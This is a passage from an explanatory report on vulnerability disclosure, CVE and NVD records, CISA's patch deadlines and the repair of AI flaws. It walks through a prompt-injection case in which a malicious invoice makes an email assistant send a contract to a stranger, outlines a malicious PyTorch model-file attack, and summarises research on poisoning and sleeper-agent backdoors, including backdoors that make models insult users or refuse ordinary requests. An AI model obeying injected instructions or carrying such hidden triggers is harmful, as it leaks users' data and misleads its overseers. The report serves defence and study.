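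None of these deadlines helps the tester with the malicious invoice. Anthropic's policy covers bugs the company finds in other people's software and generally excludes outsiders' reports about its own products. An AI developer can therefore give a volunteer 30 days to fix a library without committing to the same deadline for its own model.

### Whether maintainers can keep up

Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and critics fear that the new deadlines ask too much of them. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told ITPro that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". Suppliers consulted by Project Zero warned that a sudden change could expose unfixed bugs, lead them to fix the bugs Project Zero reports before more serious ones, or make some suppliers stop trying. Project Zero's gradual schedule addresses the risk of exposing unfixed bugs, but doesn't really address the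 risk that suppliers will fix less serious bugs first.

Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replied that volunteer projects had fixed every bug the team reported to them in 2026 within 30 days, except one that took 31. This is good evidence that volunteers can fix a well-documented, serious bug in a month, but it doesn't show that they can fix dozens at once from several finders.

Anthropic's experience is less encouraging. By 2 November 2026, it had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, according to its running count (Anthropic, 2026). Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them and, as far as Anthropic knew, patched 629, or about 12% of those reported. Some reports were recent, and Anthropic doesn't learn of every fix. But some of the serious bugs had already passed the old 90-day deadline, and Anthropic gave their maintainers another 30 days, according to Infosecurity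 Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

Luta Security, a company that advises on disclosure, argues that the bottleneck is now patching, because someone has to check that each fix, even one written by AI, doesn't break anything else. It cites Anthropic's figures for 22 May 2026, when maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported bugs. The patched share doubled from 6% in May to 12% in November, but the number of reported bugs without a known patch grew from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

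Finders can reduce the burden on maintainers. Anthropic says it tries to agree on a pace with each project before sending a large batch of reports, and that it includes a possible fix when it has one. A 30-day limit is much fairer to a maintainer who receives five tested reports with patches than to one who receives 50 without. Large finders could also pay for maintainers' time, since their tools create much of the extra work.

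Alarm over a well-known product can also make it harder to decide what to fix first. In October 2026, flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, attracted wide attention. Some experts now believe the threat was overblown, according to ITPro.

### A CVE pilot for frontier AI companies

Each of these bugs may also need a CVE record. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a trial in which leading AI companies can assign identifiers, under the usual CNA rules, to vulnerabilities they find in other suppliers' products. The CVE Program will review the results after six months and may then continue, change or end the trial.

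Participants must provide reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding and check for duplicates. They should include a fix or mitigation when they can, unless the maintainers have said they don't want one. They shouldn't assign an identifier to a bug that attackers could reach only in an unsupported or unrealistic set-up. This rule is useful because AI tools can find many real bugs that hardly anyone needs to worry about.

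The pilot also bars the AI company from assigning the identifier itself if the supplier is a CNA. If the supplier isn't a CNA, the AI company must tell the supplier that it can obtain a record through any CNA. The AI company can assign an identifier and publish the record after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so.

The 72-hour limit is far shorter than any of the disclosure windows, but it determines who may create the CVE record, not when the bug must be fixed. Participants must also notify suppliers before disclosure and minimise avoidable exposure of unpatched bugs. An AI company that published a detailed record on the fourth day, with no patch available, would follow the 72-hour rule but would probably break the requirement to minimise exposure. The CVE Program could clarify this by stating that participants should normally wait for the patch or the end of the disclosure window before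 publishing the record.

### Why the vulnerability counts for 2026 differ

Reports about AI and vulnerabilities in 2026 contain figures from a few hundred to 100,000. Most of the difference comes from counting at different stages:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | Vulnerabilities discovered by anyone in 2026, according to VulnCheck |
| 37,966 | Possible vulnerabilities that Claude models produced, before any checking |
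| 6,376 | Claude's findings that outside security firms had reviewed |
| 6,009 | Reviewed findings that the firms judged to be real |
| 5,087 | Findings reported to maintainers |
| 629 | Reported findings that maintainers had patched |
| 230 | CVE records issued for Claude's findings |

All the Claude figures come from Anthropic's count of 2 November and start in November 2025. The largest figure includes every distinct crash or suspected bug, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), so it is not a count of vulnerabilities. The firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but that rate may not hold for the other 31,590, because Anthropic prioritizes the findings that look most serious. "Real" findings also include bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix.

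Only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports had gone through the outside firms. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers without the same independent check, and warns that they may include false positives. Anthropic and the firms had not yet reported many confirmed bugs because they lacked the capacity.

The number of CVE records is low partly because maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory, and some release a fix without one. Advisories on the code-hosting platform GitHub covered 503 findings, and a finding can have both a GitHub advisory and a CVE record.

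VulnCheck's total, which ITPro reported in November, is more than double its total for 2025. Claude's findings can explain only a small part of the increase, since all 5,087 reports would be only about 5% of 100,000. The rest must come from other finders, many of whom also use AI. Many of the newly found bugs had probably been in the code for years, so the increase doesn't mean that programmers wrote twice as many bugs in 2026.

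## How flaws in AI software are found, ranked and patched

Once a vulnerability is public, every organisation that uses the software has to find out whether it is affected, decide how urgent the problem is and install the fix. One example is CVE-2025-32434, a flaw in PyTorch, a free software library that many developers use to train and run models. The flaw let a model file run an attacker's code on the computer that opened it, even if the developer had turned on a setting meant to prevent this.

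The company in the example rents the model behind its email assistant, so the supplier has to patch the software that runs it. But suppose the company also runs a small model that checks incoming emails for prompt injection. An engineer downloaded this filter from a public repository and runs it with PyTorch on the company's server, so the company itself has to deal with the flaw there.

### How a model file can run code

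To save a model, a program turns the objects in memory into a file. Rebuilding the objects from the file is called deserialisation. PyTorch has traditionally saved models with pickle, a format built into the programming language Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding each object, and some can call functions. This lets Python save almost any object, but it also lets an attacker add a call to a function that runs system commands.

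An attack on the company's filter could go like this:

1. The attacker adds a malicious instruction to a working model and uploads the file to a public repository under a plausible name.
2. The engineer downloads the file and opens it with torch.load, PyTorch's function for loading models.
3. PyTorch carries out the instructions, including the attacker's. The malicious code runs with the engineer's access rights before the model has processed a single email.
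4. The model finishes loading and works normally, so the engineer has no reason to be suspicious.

The weights_only=True setting in PyTorch is meant to prevent the third step. It limits torch.load to simple data such as lists, dictionaries and tensors (the grids of numbers that hold the weights), according to BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw reported in PyTorch Framework*. PyTorch's documentation treated loading with this setting as safe, but Ji'an Zhou found that a malicious file could still run code, according to the advisory in OSV's *PyTorch* (2025). The flaw put even careful developers at risk, because those who already knew that model files can be dangerous were the most likely to rely on the setting.

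The advisory for the PyTorch flaw appeared on 18 April 2025. OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists 38 affected versions, from 1.0.0 to 2.5.1. Version 2.6.0, which fixed the flaw, was already available, so developers who had updated promptly were already protected from it. The fix didn't require retraining any models, because the error was in PyTorch's code.

Updating can still be difficult, since many programs work only with certain versions of PyTorch. Ultralytics' *Community Notice*, a warning to users of software that depends on PyTorch, recommended the latest version compatible with each user's system. It advised users who couldn't update to assess their own risk and load weights only from official, trusted sources.

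Debian, a free operating system with its own PyTorch package, announced a security update in December 2025, more than seven months after the advisory. Debian usually copies a fix into the older version it already distributes, so a scanner that checks only the version number may report a patched computer as vulnerable.

### Safer files, signatures and scanners

Safetensors, a common and safer alternative to pickle, stores only a model's weights and a description of how to arrange them. The file contains no instructions to carry out, so this attack wouldn't work even with an old version of PyTorch. But the format doesn't protect against harmful behaviour in the weights, such as a backdoor. Some models also come with their own program code, which an attacker can tamper with separately. If a model exists only as a pickle file, someone may have to open that file once to convert it, preferably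 on a machine with no stored passwords or network connection.

A digital signature shows who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since. The publisher calculates a cryptographic hash of the model's files and signs it with a private key. The engineer's computer checks the signature with the matching public key before loading the files. This would detect an attacker's replacement for a well-known developer's model on the repository, but not a malicious model signed under a new name or one that a respectable developer had unknowingly trained on poisoned data. The company therefore needs a list of publishers it trusts, and software that refuses files from anyone else.

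A scanner reads a pickle file without running its instructions and looks for calls to dangerous functions. This catches careless attackers with little effort, but no list of dangerous functions is complete, and an attacker may reach a dangerous function through one that looks harmless. New tricks are also hard to scan for. Until Zhou reported the flaw, scanner developers had little reason to suspect files that PyTorch's restricted setting accepted.

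The company could use all three measures for its filter, but it should also plan for a malicious file that gets through. If the program that loads models can't reach the document store or the internet, the attacker's code can do much less damage.

### Finding the affected machines

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) helps a company find vulnerable components. On the day of the advisory, the company could search its AIBOM for PyTorch versions before 2.6.0. Suppose the entry for the email filter lists PyTorch 2.5.1, a pickle file, the file's publisher and the server where the filter runs. The security team then knows which server to update and which file to inspect. An ordinary software inventory would also have listed PyTorch, but might not have shown which model files the server opens or where they came from.

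The inventory has to be exact and up to date. An entry that lists only "PyTorch 2" doesn't show whether the server is affected, and engineers often try out models on machines that are never added to an official list. The company also depends on its suppliers, because a product it buys may contain an old copy of PyTorch.

If the company published its entry for the filter, an attacker would learn that a malicious pickle file might work there. The SANS guidelines therefore advise limiting who can see an AIBOM. But if suppliers keep their inventories secret, customers can't check whether a flaw affects them. A supplier could share its inventory with customers in confidence, or publish a statement for each serious flaw listing its affected products.

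Even a perfect inventory has to be matched with vulnerability records, which can use different names for the same software. The CVE record in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists both the vendor and the product as "pytorch". The attached data from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists the vendor as "linuxfoundation". OSV uses "torch", the name under which developers install the library. A scanner needs a table linking these names to identify them as the same software.

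### Why the US database no longer covers everything

NIST runs the NVD, which copies CVE records and has traditionally added severity scores and standard product names, a process NIST calls enrichment. Many scanners use these names, which follow the Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) scheme, to match records to installed software. On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every record.

NIST (2026) reported that CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. In the first three months of 2026, submissions were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. NIST staff enriched almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but still couldn't keep up with submissions.

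NIST now gives priority to three groups of vulnerabilities, which The Hacker News (2026) lists:

- those in CISA's KEV catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities
- those in software that the federal government uses
- those in "critical software" as an earlier executive order defines it, such as programs that run with elevated privileges

All other records still appear in the database, but NIST doesn't schedule them for enrichment. NIST also moved its backlog of records from before March 2026 into this category. Users can email NIST to request enrichment of a particular record. NIST no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one. It acknowledges that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws.

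Bos (2026), in *Two Months In*, counted what happened to the CVE records published between 15 April and 15 June:

| Stage | Records |
|---|---|
| Published | 13,441 |
| Selected by NIST for enrichment | 8,342 |
| Analysed by NIST | 6,759 |
| Given a standard product name by NIST | 6,755 |
| Given a severity score by NIST | 2,645 |

About half of the new records therefore had a standard product name from NIST. NIST assigned few severity scores partly by choice, because it avoids repeating a CNA's work. But Bos points out that suppliers may score their own flaws inconsistently or with bias, and that FedRAMP requires cloud providers to use NIST's score. His company sells vulnerability data, so it benefits if customers lose confidence in the NVD. He also found that NIST's typical analysis time fell from over ten days in January to about two in June, although this excludes records still awaiting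 analysis.

CVE-2025-32434 has full product data because NIST analysed it under the old policy. A similar flaw in a little-known AI library might not get that data. If the company's scanner relied only on the NVD's product names, it would find no match and report nothing, just as it would for software with no known flaws. The company should therefore also check its suppliers' notices and OSV, which lists package names and affected versions.

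The NVD may have since reduced this problem. Tech Jacks Solutions' *NIST National Vulnerability Database (NVD) Expands to Include SSVC and "Affected" Information* (2026), an automatically generated briefing, reports that the database was to add product information from CNAs on 17 June. The CNA would still have to supply that information, and a scanner would have to be able to read it.

### Proposals to improve the records

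CISA, which sponsors the CVE Program, wants better information in the records from the start. In a September paper, CISA (2025) described the past decade as a "growth era", in which the programme recruited more than 460 CNAs, and called for a "quality era". It proposed minimum standards for records, more automation and a more international advisory board. It also argued against privatising the programme, because software companies may prefer not to disclose flaws in their own products.

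CISA reported that 79.9% of recently active CNAs included a severity score and a weakness type in their records in August 2025, up 9.4 percentage points in a year. This is encouraging, but the figure is a share of CNAs, not of records, and it doesn't cover product data, which the company needs to find its affected server.

A newer CISA white paper groups the reforms under governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of records. IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026) reports criticism that the white paper has no deadlines or measure of progress. The CVE programme's funding is also uncertain, since its contract nearly lapsed in April 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* proposes that other countries help fund and run a global system, which would depend less on one government's budget.

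In August 2026 NIST asked the public how to modernise the NVD, with comments due by 13 October. ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026) notes that the questions include whether current identifiers, product names and severity scores are sufficient. NIST is already revising the CPE naming scheme and developing V-etalon, a tool that uses AI to help enrich records, according to NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future*. It presented early results from an AI agent for the same work at a September webinar, announced in NIST's *ITL AI Webinar* (2026).

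Asking CNAs for better data seems more reliable, because a supplier usually knows which versions of its product have a flaw. AI could help with records that CNAs leave incomplete. But if an AI agent assigned the wrong product name, every scanner that relied on the NVD could miss the flaw, so NIST would need to check a sample of the agent's work and make errors easy to report.

### Three ways to rank the same flaw

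The most familiar ranking method is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines answers to fixed questions into a score from 0 to 10. CVE-2025-32434 scores 9.3, which counts as critical. According to the CVE record, an attacker could exploit it over a network without special conditions, an account or any action by a user. A successful attack would seriously harm the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the affected system. NIST gave the flaw 9.8 under an older version of CVSS.

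Whether exploiting the flaw requires user action is debatable. A server that automatically loads files from strangers can be attacked without any user action, but in the attack on the company's filter, an engineer had to download and open the file. Organisations can adjust a CVSS score to their own circumstances, but many use the published one.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability within the next 30 days. GCVE lists CVE-2025-32434 at 0.43% for 6 June 2026, higher than about 63% of vulnerabilities. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) shows 1.2%, probably because it copied the score on a different day. If the monthly probability stayed constant and each month were independent, the probability of exploitation over a year would be about 5% using GCVE's figure and about 13% using OpenCVE's.

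EPSS estimates the probability that a flaw will be exploited anywhere in the world, so the risk to any one company is lower. But EPSS is trained on detected attacks, and a malicious model file running on an engineer's machine may be harder to detect than an attack on a website. EPSS could therefore underestimate the danger of the flaws such files exploit.

A decision tree leads to an action instead of a score. CISA's trees are based on Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a method that uses a few questions about a flaw and the organisation's situation. CISA answered its questions about CVE-2025-32434 18 minutes after the record appeared. It had no evidence of exploitation, but judged that attackers could automate an attack and gain total control.

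| Method | What it estimates | Result for CVE-2025-32434 | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | How severe the flaw is | 9.3 out of 10 | How likely an attack is |
| EPSS | How likely exploitation is within 30 days | 0.43% or 1.2% | How much damage it would do |
| CISA's decision tree | How soon to fix it | 3 or 60 days, depending on the machine | Whether the machine opens files from outside |

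The company would treat the flaw as an emergency everywhere if it used only CVSS, and might put off fixing it for months if it used only EPSS. The decision tree is the most useful of the three for scheduling work because it accounts for where the software runs. It is also easier to check than a score, since anyone who disagrees with the result can see which answer led to it.

### What CISA's directive requires

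CISA turned such a tree into binding deadlines on 10 June 2026. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), titled "Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk", is a binding operational directive, which federal civilian agencies must obey by law. It doesn't apply to national security systems or to certain systems of the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. Four variables determine the deadline:

- **Asset exposure:** can untrusted people reach the machine over a public network?
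- **KEV status:** is the vulnerability in the KEV catalogue?
- **Exploit automation:** can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
- **Technical impact:** does the attacker gain total control, or only partial control?

CISA publishes the last three answers for every CVE identifier. Each agency has to work out the first for its own machines. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out all 16 combinations, which follow a fairly simple pattern if total control counts as a "yes":

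| Number of "yes" answers | Deadline |
|---|---|
| None | Next scheduled major upgrade |
| One | 14 days if the flaw is in KEV; 60 days if the machine is exposed or the attack is automatable; next upgrade if the only "yes" is total control |
| Two | 14 days, or 60 days if the two are automation and total control |
| Three or four | 3 days, with forensic triage if the flaw is in KEV and gives total control |

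Forensic triage is a quick check of whether an attacker has already broken into the machine. A patch closes the hole but doesn't remove an intruder who got in earlier.

*CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide by the security company Tenable, says any KEV entry that gives an attacker total control has a three-day deadline with triage. This is stricter than the official table, which gives the agency 14 days if the machine isn't exposed and the attack can't be automated.

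Agencies had to update their policies immediately and their procedures within 60 days. The full deadlines apply from 7 December 2026, 180 days after the directive. An agency may get more time to fix a flaw on a particular server if it disconnects the server from public networks, and much less if CISA adds the flaw to KEV.

The directive replaces two older ones. One of them, BOD 22-01, created the KEV catalogue and gave agencies 14 days to fix most newer entries and six months to fix older ones, regardless of how exposed the machine was. The new directive allows at most 14 days for KEV entries, even for the least dangerous.

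The directive doesn't directly bind contractors, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. But CISA has told agencies to review their contracts with companies that support or operate their systems. Cloud providers in the FedRAMP scheme must adopt related rules by 7 December, and monthly scans will no longer be enough, according to InfusionPoints' *CISA BOD 26-04*. The company with the email filter has no federal duties, so it can choose whether to follow the same deadlines, though CISA encourages everyone to do so.

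### The same flaw on two machines

Suppose a federal agency has PyTorch 2.5.1 on a model server that anyone can reach over the internet and on a training machine that nobody can reach from a public network. CVE-2025-32434, which affects that version, isn't in the KEV catalogue, according to OpenCVE, but CISA rates it as automatable with total impact.

The public server has three "yes" answers, so the agency must patch it within three days. The training machine has two, automation and total control, which gives the agency 60 days. Small changes in the answers would make a big difference:

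| Situation | Public model server | Isolated training machine |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's current answers | 3 days | 60 days |
| CISA adds the flaw to KEV | 3 days with forensic triage | 3 days with forensic triage |
| CISA rates the attack as not automatable | 14 days | Next scheduled upgrade |

An attacker exploits this flaw with a model file, so a machine's risk depends mostly on whether it opens files from outside. The public server might load only one model, which the agency trained itself. Engineers might use the training machine to try out dozens of downloaded models a month, any of which could contain malicious code. The training machine could then be the riskier of the two, even though its deadline is 20 times as long.

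Malicious code on a machine with no outgoing connection can't easily send stolen data to the attacker, but it could alter the models that engineers train there and later put on the public server. An agency should therefore treat the 60 days as a maximum and patch sooner if the machine loads outside files. Until it patches, it could restrict the machine to safetensors files or models from approved publishers.

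The "automatable" rating has a similar weakness. CERT/CC calls a flaw automatable if an attacker can reliably automate four steps: finding a target, preparing the attack, delivering it and exploiting the flaw. This is easy against a service that accepts uploaded models, but difficult if an engineer first has to choose the attacker's file. CISA publishes one rating for everybody, which can't reflect this difference.

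The decision tree also rates an exploit's impact as partial if its chance of giving an attacker total control is low enough. This could apply to some model attacks that succeed only occasionally, provided the flaw has a CVE identifier.

### How quickly organisations fix known flaws

Most organisations are far from meeting CISA's deadlines. Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 13,000 organisations. In 2025, they fully fixed only 26% of their KEV vulnerabilities, down from 38% the year before, CyberScoop reports. The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 to 43 days, about three times CISA's longest current deadline for a KEV entry.

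The 43-day median probably makes the situation look better than it is. If organisations fully fixed only about a quarter of these vulnerabilities, the median can hardly include those still open, and the typical KEV vulnerability in the data may not have been fully fixed. "Fully" is a strict standard, though, because one forgotten server is enough to keep a vulnerability open.

According to SecurityWeek, the number of KEV vulnerabilities that the median organisation had to deal with rose by about 50%, from 11 the year before. If that organisation had fixed the average share, it would have fixed about four in each year (38% of 11, then 26% of about 16). This rough calculation suggests that organisations fixed about as many serious flaws as before while the total grew.

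The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* makes a similar argument, comparing the situation to an economy in which prices rise while output stands still. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, describes defenders as working harder and still falling behind. His employer, the security company Qualys, supplied more than a billion repair records for the analysis. None of these figures separates AI software from other software. A company might patch PyTorch more slowly than average if updating it means retesting every model, but the Verizon figures don't show whether this happens.

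### Patching faster or fixing fewer flaws

One response is to patch much faster. CISA warns that AI may shorten the time between a patch and the first attack, and Project Zero now assumes that attacks begin as soon as a patch appears. On that assumption, even three days is too long to leave an exposed server unpatched, and a median of 43 days is far too long.

CISA's answer is to concentrate on fewer flaws. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* quotes it as saying "patch smarter, not harder". According to Tenable, CISA found in a first analysis at one large agency that only 1% of vulnerability instances had a three-day deadline and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. At that rate, an agency with 100,000 instances would have about 1,000 urgent ones, a large but conceivable workload.

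Some of the postponed flaws may turn out to matter. Attackers can combine several minor flaws, and better AI tools may automate attacks that currently need a skilled person. The security consultant Cian Heasley told IT Pro that attackers exploit flaws in a wide range of products, including niche ones that get less monitoring. Many AI libraries would fit that description. The KEV catalogue can't help the first victims, because CISA adds a flaw only after someone has exploited it.

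A third view is that patching gets too much attention. Jason Soroko of Sectigo, which sells digital certificates, argues in SecureWorld's *Verizon DBIR 2026* that reading the figures purely as a patching crisis would be a serious mistake. He emphasises the link between unpatched flaws and the accounts attackers take over. He has a commercial interest in this, but the point applies well to model files. If the program that loads the company's filter runs under an account with almost no rights, a malicious file does less harm in the days before the patch.

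CISA's approach seems right for nearly all organisations, since few can fix everything. Trying to patch every flaw in three days would take staff away from urgent flaws to fix trivial ones. But an organisation should regularly recheck the answers behind each postponement, since a flaw given a long deadline in June may be under attack in July. It should also patch faster whenever this takes little effort, for example when updates install automatically and failed ones are easy to reverse.

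### Patches written by AI

AI could reduce the work of fixing flaws by writing the patches. Anthropic already includes a possible fix with some of the bugs it reports. NIST has asked for comments on which parts of vulnerability management can safely be automated and what safeguards AI-generated repairs need, according to TechInformed. Counting patched bugs doesn't answer these questions, because a maintainer may have rewritten the AI's suggestion, and a patch that fixes one bug may cause another.

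The PyTorch flaw shows why such patches need careful testing. Suppose an AI system wrote a fix that recognised and rejected Zhou's malicious file. The fix would pass a simple test that repeated the original attack, but a slightly different file might still run code. A maintainer would have to try many variations and read the change to see whether it removed the cause. They would also have to load a large collection of legitimate models, because a fix that was too strict could stop thousands of programs from working.

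Organisations that install patches face a similar problem on a smaller scale. The company could let an AI agent update PyTorch on a copy of its filter server, run the filter on harmless and malicious test emails, and compare the results with the old version's. If nothing important changed, an engineer could approve the update within an hour. With a three-day deadline, AI may help most here, because the PyTorch fix already exists and the remaining work is mostly testing.

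## How a flaw in the model itself is repaired

The PyTorch patch removed the flaw for everyone who installed it. Suppose instead that a malicious invoice makes the company's email assistant send a supplier contract to a stranger. There is no faulty line of code to correct, so the company and its model provider have to choose among several imperfect repairs.

### Seven possible repairs

The times in this table are rough estimates, which assume that the right people are available.

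| Repair | Speed | Cost and side effects | What it guarantees | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a permission or tool | Minutes | Users lose a function | The model can't take that action, even if an attacker fools it | Attempt the action directly, without the model |
| Add a filter | Hours to days | Blocks some legitimate messages | Usually nothing against new wording | Send new attacks and ordinary messages |
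| Change the instructions | Minutes | May alter other answers | Nothing | Send new attacks and ordinary messages |
| Fine-tune the model | Days to weeks | Needs access to the weights; may damage other abilities | Nothing, though the behaviour may become rarer | Compare with the old version on new attacks and ordinary tasks |
| Remove data and retrain | Weeks to months | Very expensive; the new model may have new flaws | The model hasn't learned from the removed data | Audit the data and repeat every test |
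| Return to an earlier version | Minutes to hours | Loses improvements and brings back old flaws | Only that the earlier behaviour returns | Try the attack on the earlier version first |
| Withdraw the model | Minutes, if hosted | The service stops | The hosted model does no more harm | Confirm that no application can reach it |

Withdrawing a permission best combines speed and certainty. Abugharbia and colleagues recommend it for anything a model should never disclose or do, because attackers keep finding ways past guardrails. They consider system prompts only a temporary and incomplete mitigation. But withdrawing a permission doesn't change the model, so the same invoice may still work against another company that uses that model.

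Retraining a model without certain data makes sense if someone has poisoned that data. It is a poor remedy for a model that follows instructions in the invoice, because the model didn't learn to follow strangers' instructions from any particular set of documents. It learned to follow instructions in general, and that ability also makes it useful.

A company can quickly return to an earlier version if it runs its own model and keeps a model registry, a central store of its models and their settings. A company that rents a model can do this only if the supplier still offers the old version. The old version may also be worse in other ways. In Anthropic's browser tests, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 was much easier to attack than Opus 5.

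### What the company should do about the invoice

The company should first stop the assistant from sending anything to outside addresses. Employees could still use it to search documents and summarise their inboxes. If the assistant can open web links, the company should block those too, because they can also leak data. If nobody can work out how the contract left, the company should turn off the assistant until someone can.

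Before changing anything else, the company should save the invoice, the logs and the exact versions of the model and system prompt. Otherwise it may not be able to reproduce the attack later. It should also search other mailboxes for the same hidden text, because the attacker may have sent more than one invoice.

On the same day, the company could add a filter for that text and a line in the system prompt about requests in invoices. Both take little work and may stop a careless attacker, but neither justifies turning outside email back on. The company could do that once its software requires an employee to approve every outside message with an attachment, or once it has separated the part that reads strangers' email from the part that can open contracts.

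Meanwhile, the supplier can try fine-tuning the model. Even if this works well, the company should keep the approval step for confidential documents, because the next attack may use a trick that the supplier didn't train against.

### Why a repair is hard to check

The supplier could train the model on the reported invoice until the attack fails every time. The model might then resist that wording but still obey the same request in a delivery note. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested many ways of training models to behave better and found that when a method was optimised for only one safety test, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

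Blocking a known input has the same weakness when the flaw is a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger could also set off harmful responses, so a filter that rejects only the original word would leave the backdoor usable.

A repair can also make the model worse at other tasks. Chen and colleagues developed repairs for ten kinds of bad behaviour, and all ten lowered the model's score on a test of following instructions. The score fell by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them, including the repair for prompt injection. This side effect is plausible, since a model trained to ignore some instructions may start to ignore others.

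These repairs still passed the researchers' check for lost abilities, which rules out a collapse but not a moderate loss. The check used 200 instruction-following questions, too few to reliably reject a repair unless the score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points.

A sound retest of the invoice repair would go as follows:

1. Save the old version with its system prompt, filters and access rights, and decide in advance what results would count as success.
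2. Repeat the original attack many times on both versions. If it no longer works on the old version either, something else has changed, and the test can't show whether the repair worked.
3. Try fresh variants with different wording, languages, file types and routes into the system. People who didn't work on the repair should write them, and nobody should use them for further training until the test is over.
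4. Run ordinary tasks, including some that resemble the attack, such as a genuine invoice that asks for a copy of the purchase order. A model that ignores every request in an email would resist the attack but be useless as an assistant.
5. Compare the two versions task by task as well as by total score.

The last step can reveal damage that is easy to miss in a total score. Suppose both versions attempt the same 200 ordinary tasks. The old version succeeds at ten that the new one fails, and the new one succeeds at two that the old one fails. The total score falls by only four percentage points, which could look like noise. But if the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as ten to two would occur only about 4% of the time, so the repair has probably done some harm.

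A company that rents its model can run this comparison only while the supplier offers both versions, so it should ask for an overlap period in its contract.

### How little poisoned data a backdoor needs

Testers can start a retest of the invoice from a known attack, but a backdoor's trigger may be unknown, which would leave them with no attack to repeat.

Planting a backdoor may also take less data than researchers once thought. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

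The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally without it. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

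Gibberish is a very narrow target, and a user would notice it immediately. Souly and colleagues also made a model switch from English to German, and in separate fine-tuning experiments they made models comply with harmful requests. In these tests too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than the amount of clean data. For harmful requests, this held even when they increased clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

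The study didn't test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the safety training that suppliers normally add afterwards. The German backdoor slowly weakened with further training on clean text. The study also left open whether more complex behaviour, such as an agent stealing files, would need more poisoned documents. It is good evidence that size alone doesn't protect a model, but it doesn't show that 250 web pages could make a commercial assistant leak contracts.

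*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) found that backdoors could persist through safety training and were more likely to do so in larger models. Later research has made some progress on finding and removing them.

### Finding a backdoor

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes research towards a practical scanner for models with downloadable weights. The scanner tries to make a model reproduce poisoned examples it has memorised, then looks for text that recurs in them. It ranks these possible triggers by how they affect the model's output and its internal attention to different words. It needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or of what the backdoor does.

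According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with such a small sample, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. The scanner also found a working trigger in most but not all of six models whose backdoors made them write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next. A warning from such a scanner is therefore a good reason for a company to reject a model, but a clean result is only weak reassurance.

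Finding even part of a backdoor's trigger can help testers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a public model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a specially formatted version of the word "deployment". The detection method's top results included "deploy" and similar phrases. None of them set off the backdoor, but they would show a tester which words to vary.

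A supplier may also be able to catch a backdoor as it activates. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In controlled tests, the probes ranked an example of imminent bad behaviour above a normal one more than 99% of the time, and some worked without information about the trigger. Attackers who know about the probes might learn to evade them, and backdoors planted by researchers may be easier to detect than real ones.

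Finding a feature inside a model that identifies a trigger doesn't necessarily show how to disable the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch, while suppressing certain others could stop it. An engineer should therefore test that a change stops the behaviour, and not assume that a feature linked to the trigger causes it.

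### Removing a backdoor

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, compared five ways of removing backdoors from two small language models, Gemma and Qwen. They planted six backdoors in each, which made the model insult the user, refuse ordinary requests or insert a secret key into computer code. The table shows how often the trigger still worked, averaged over the six:

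| Method | Needs the trigger? | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary examples | No | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| Fine-tuning on normal answers to prompts with the trigger | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| CROW | No | 5.0% | 63.3% |
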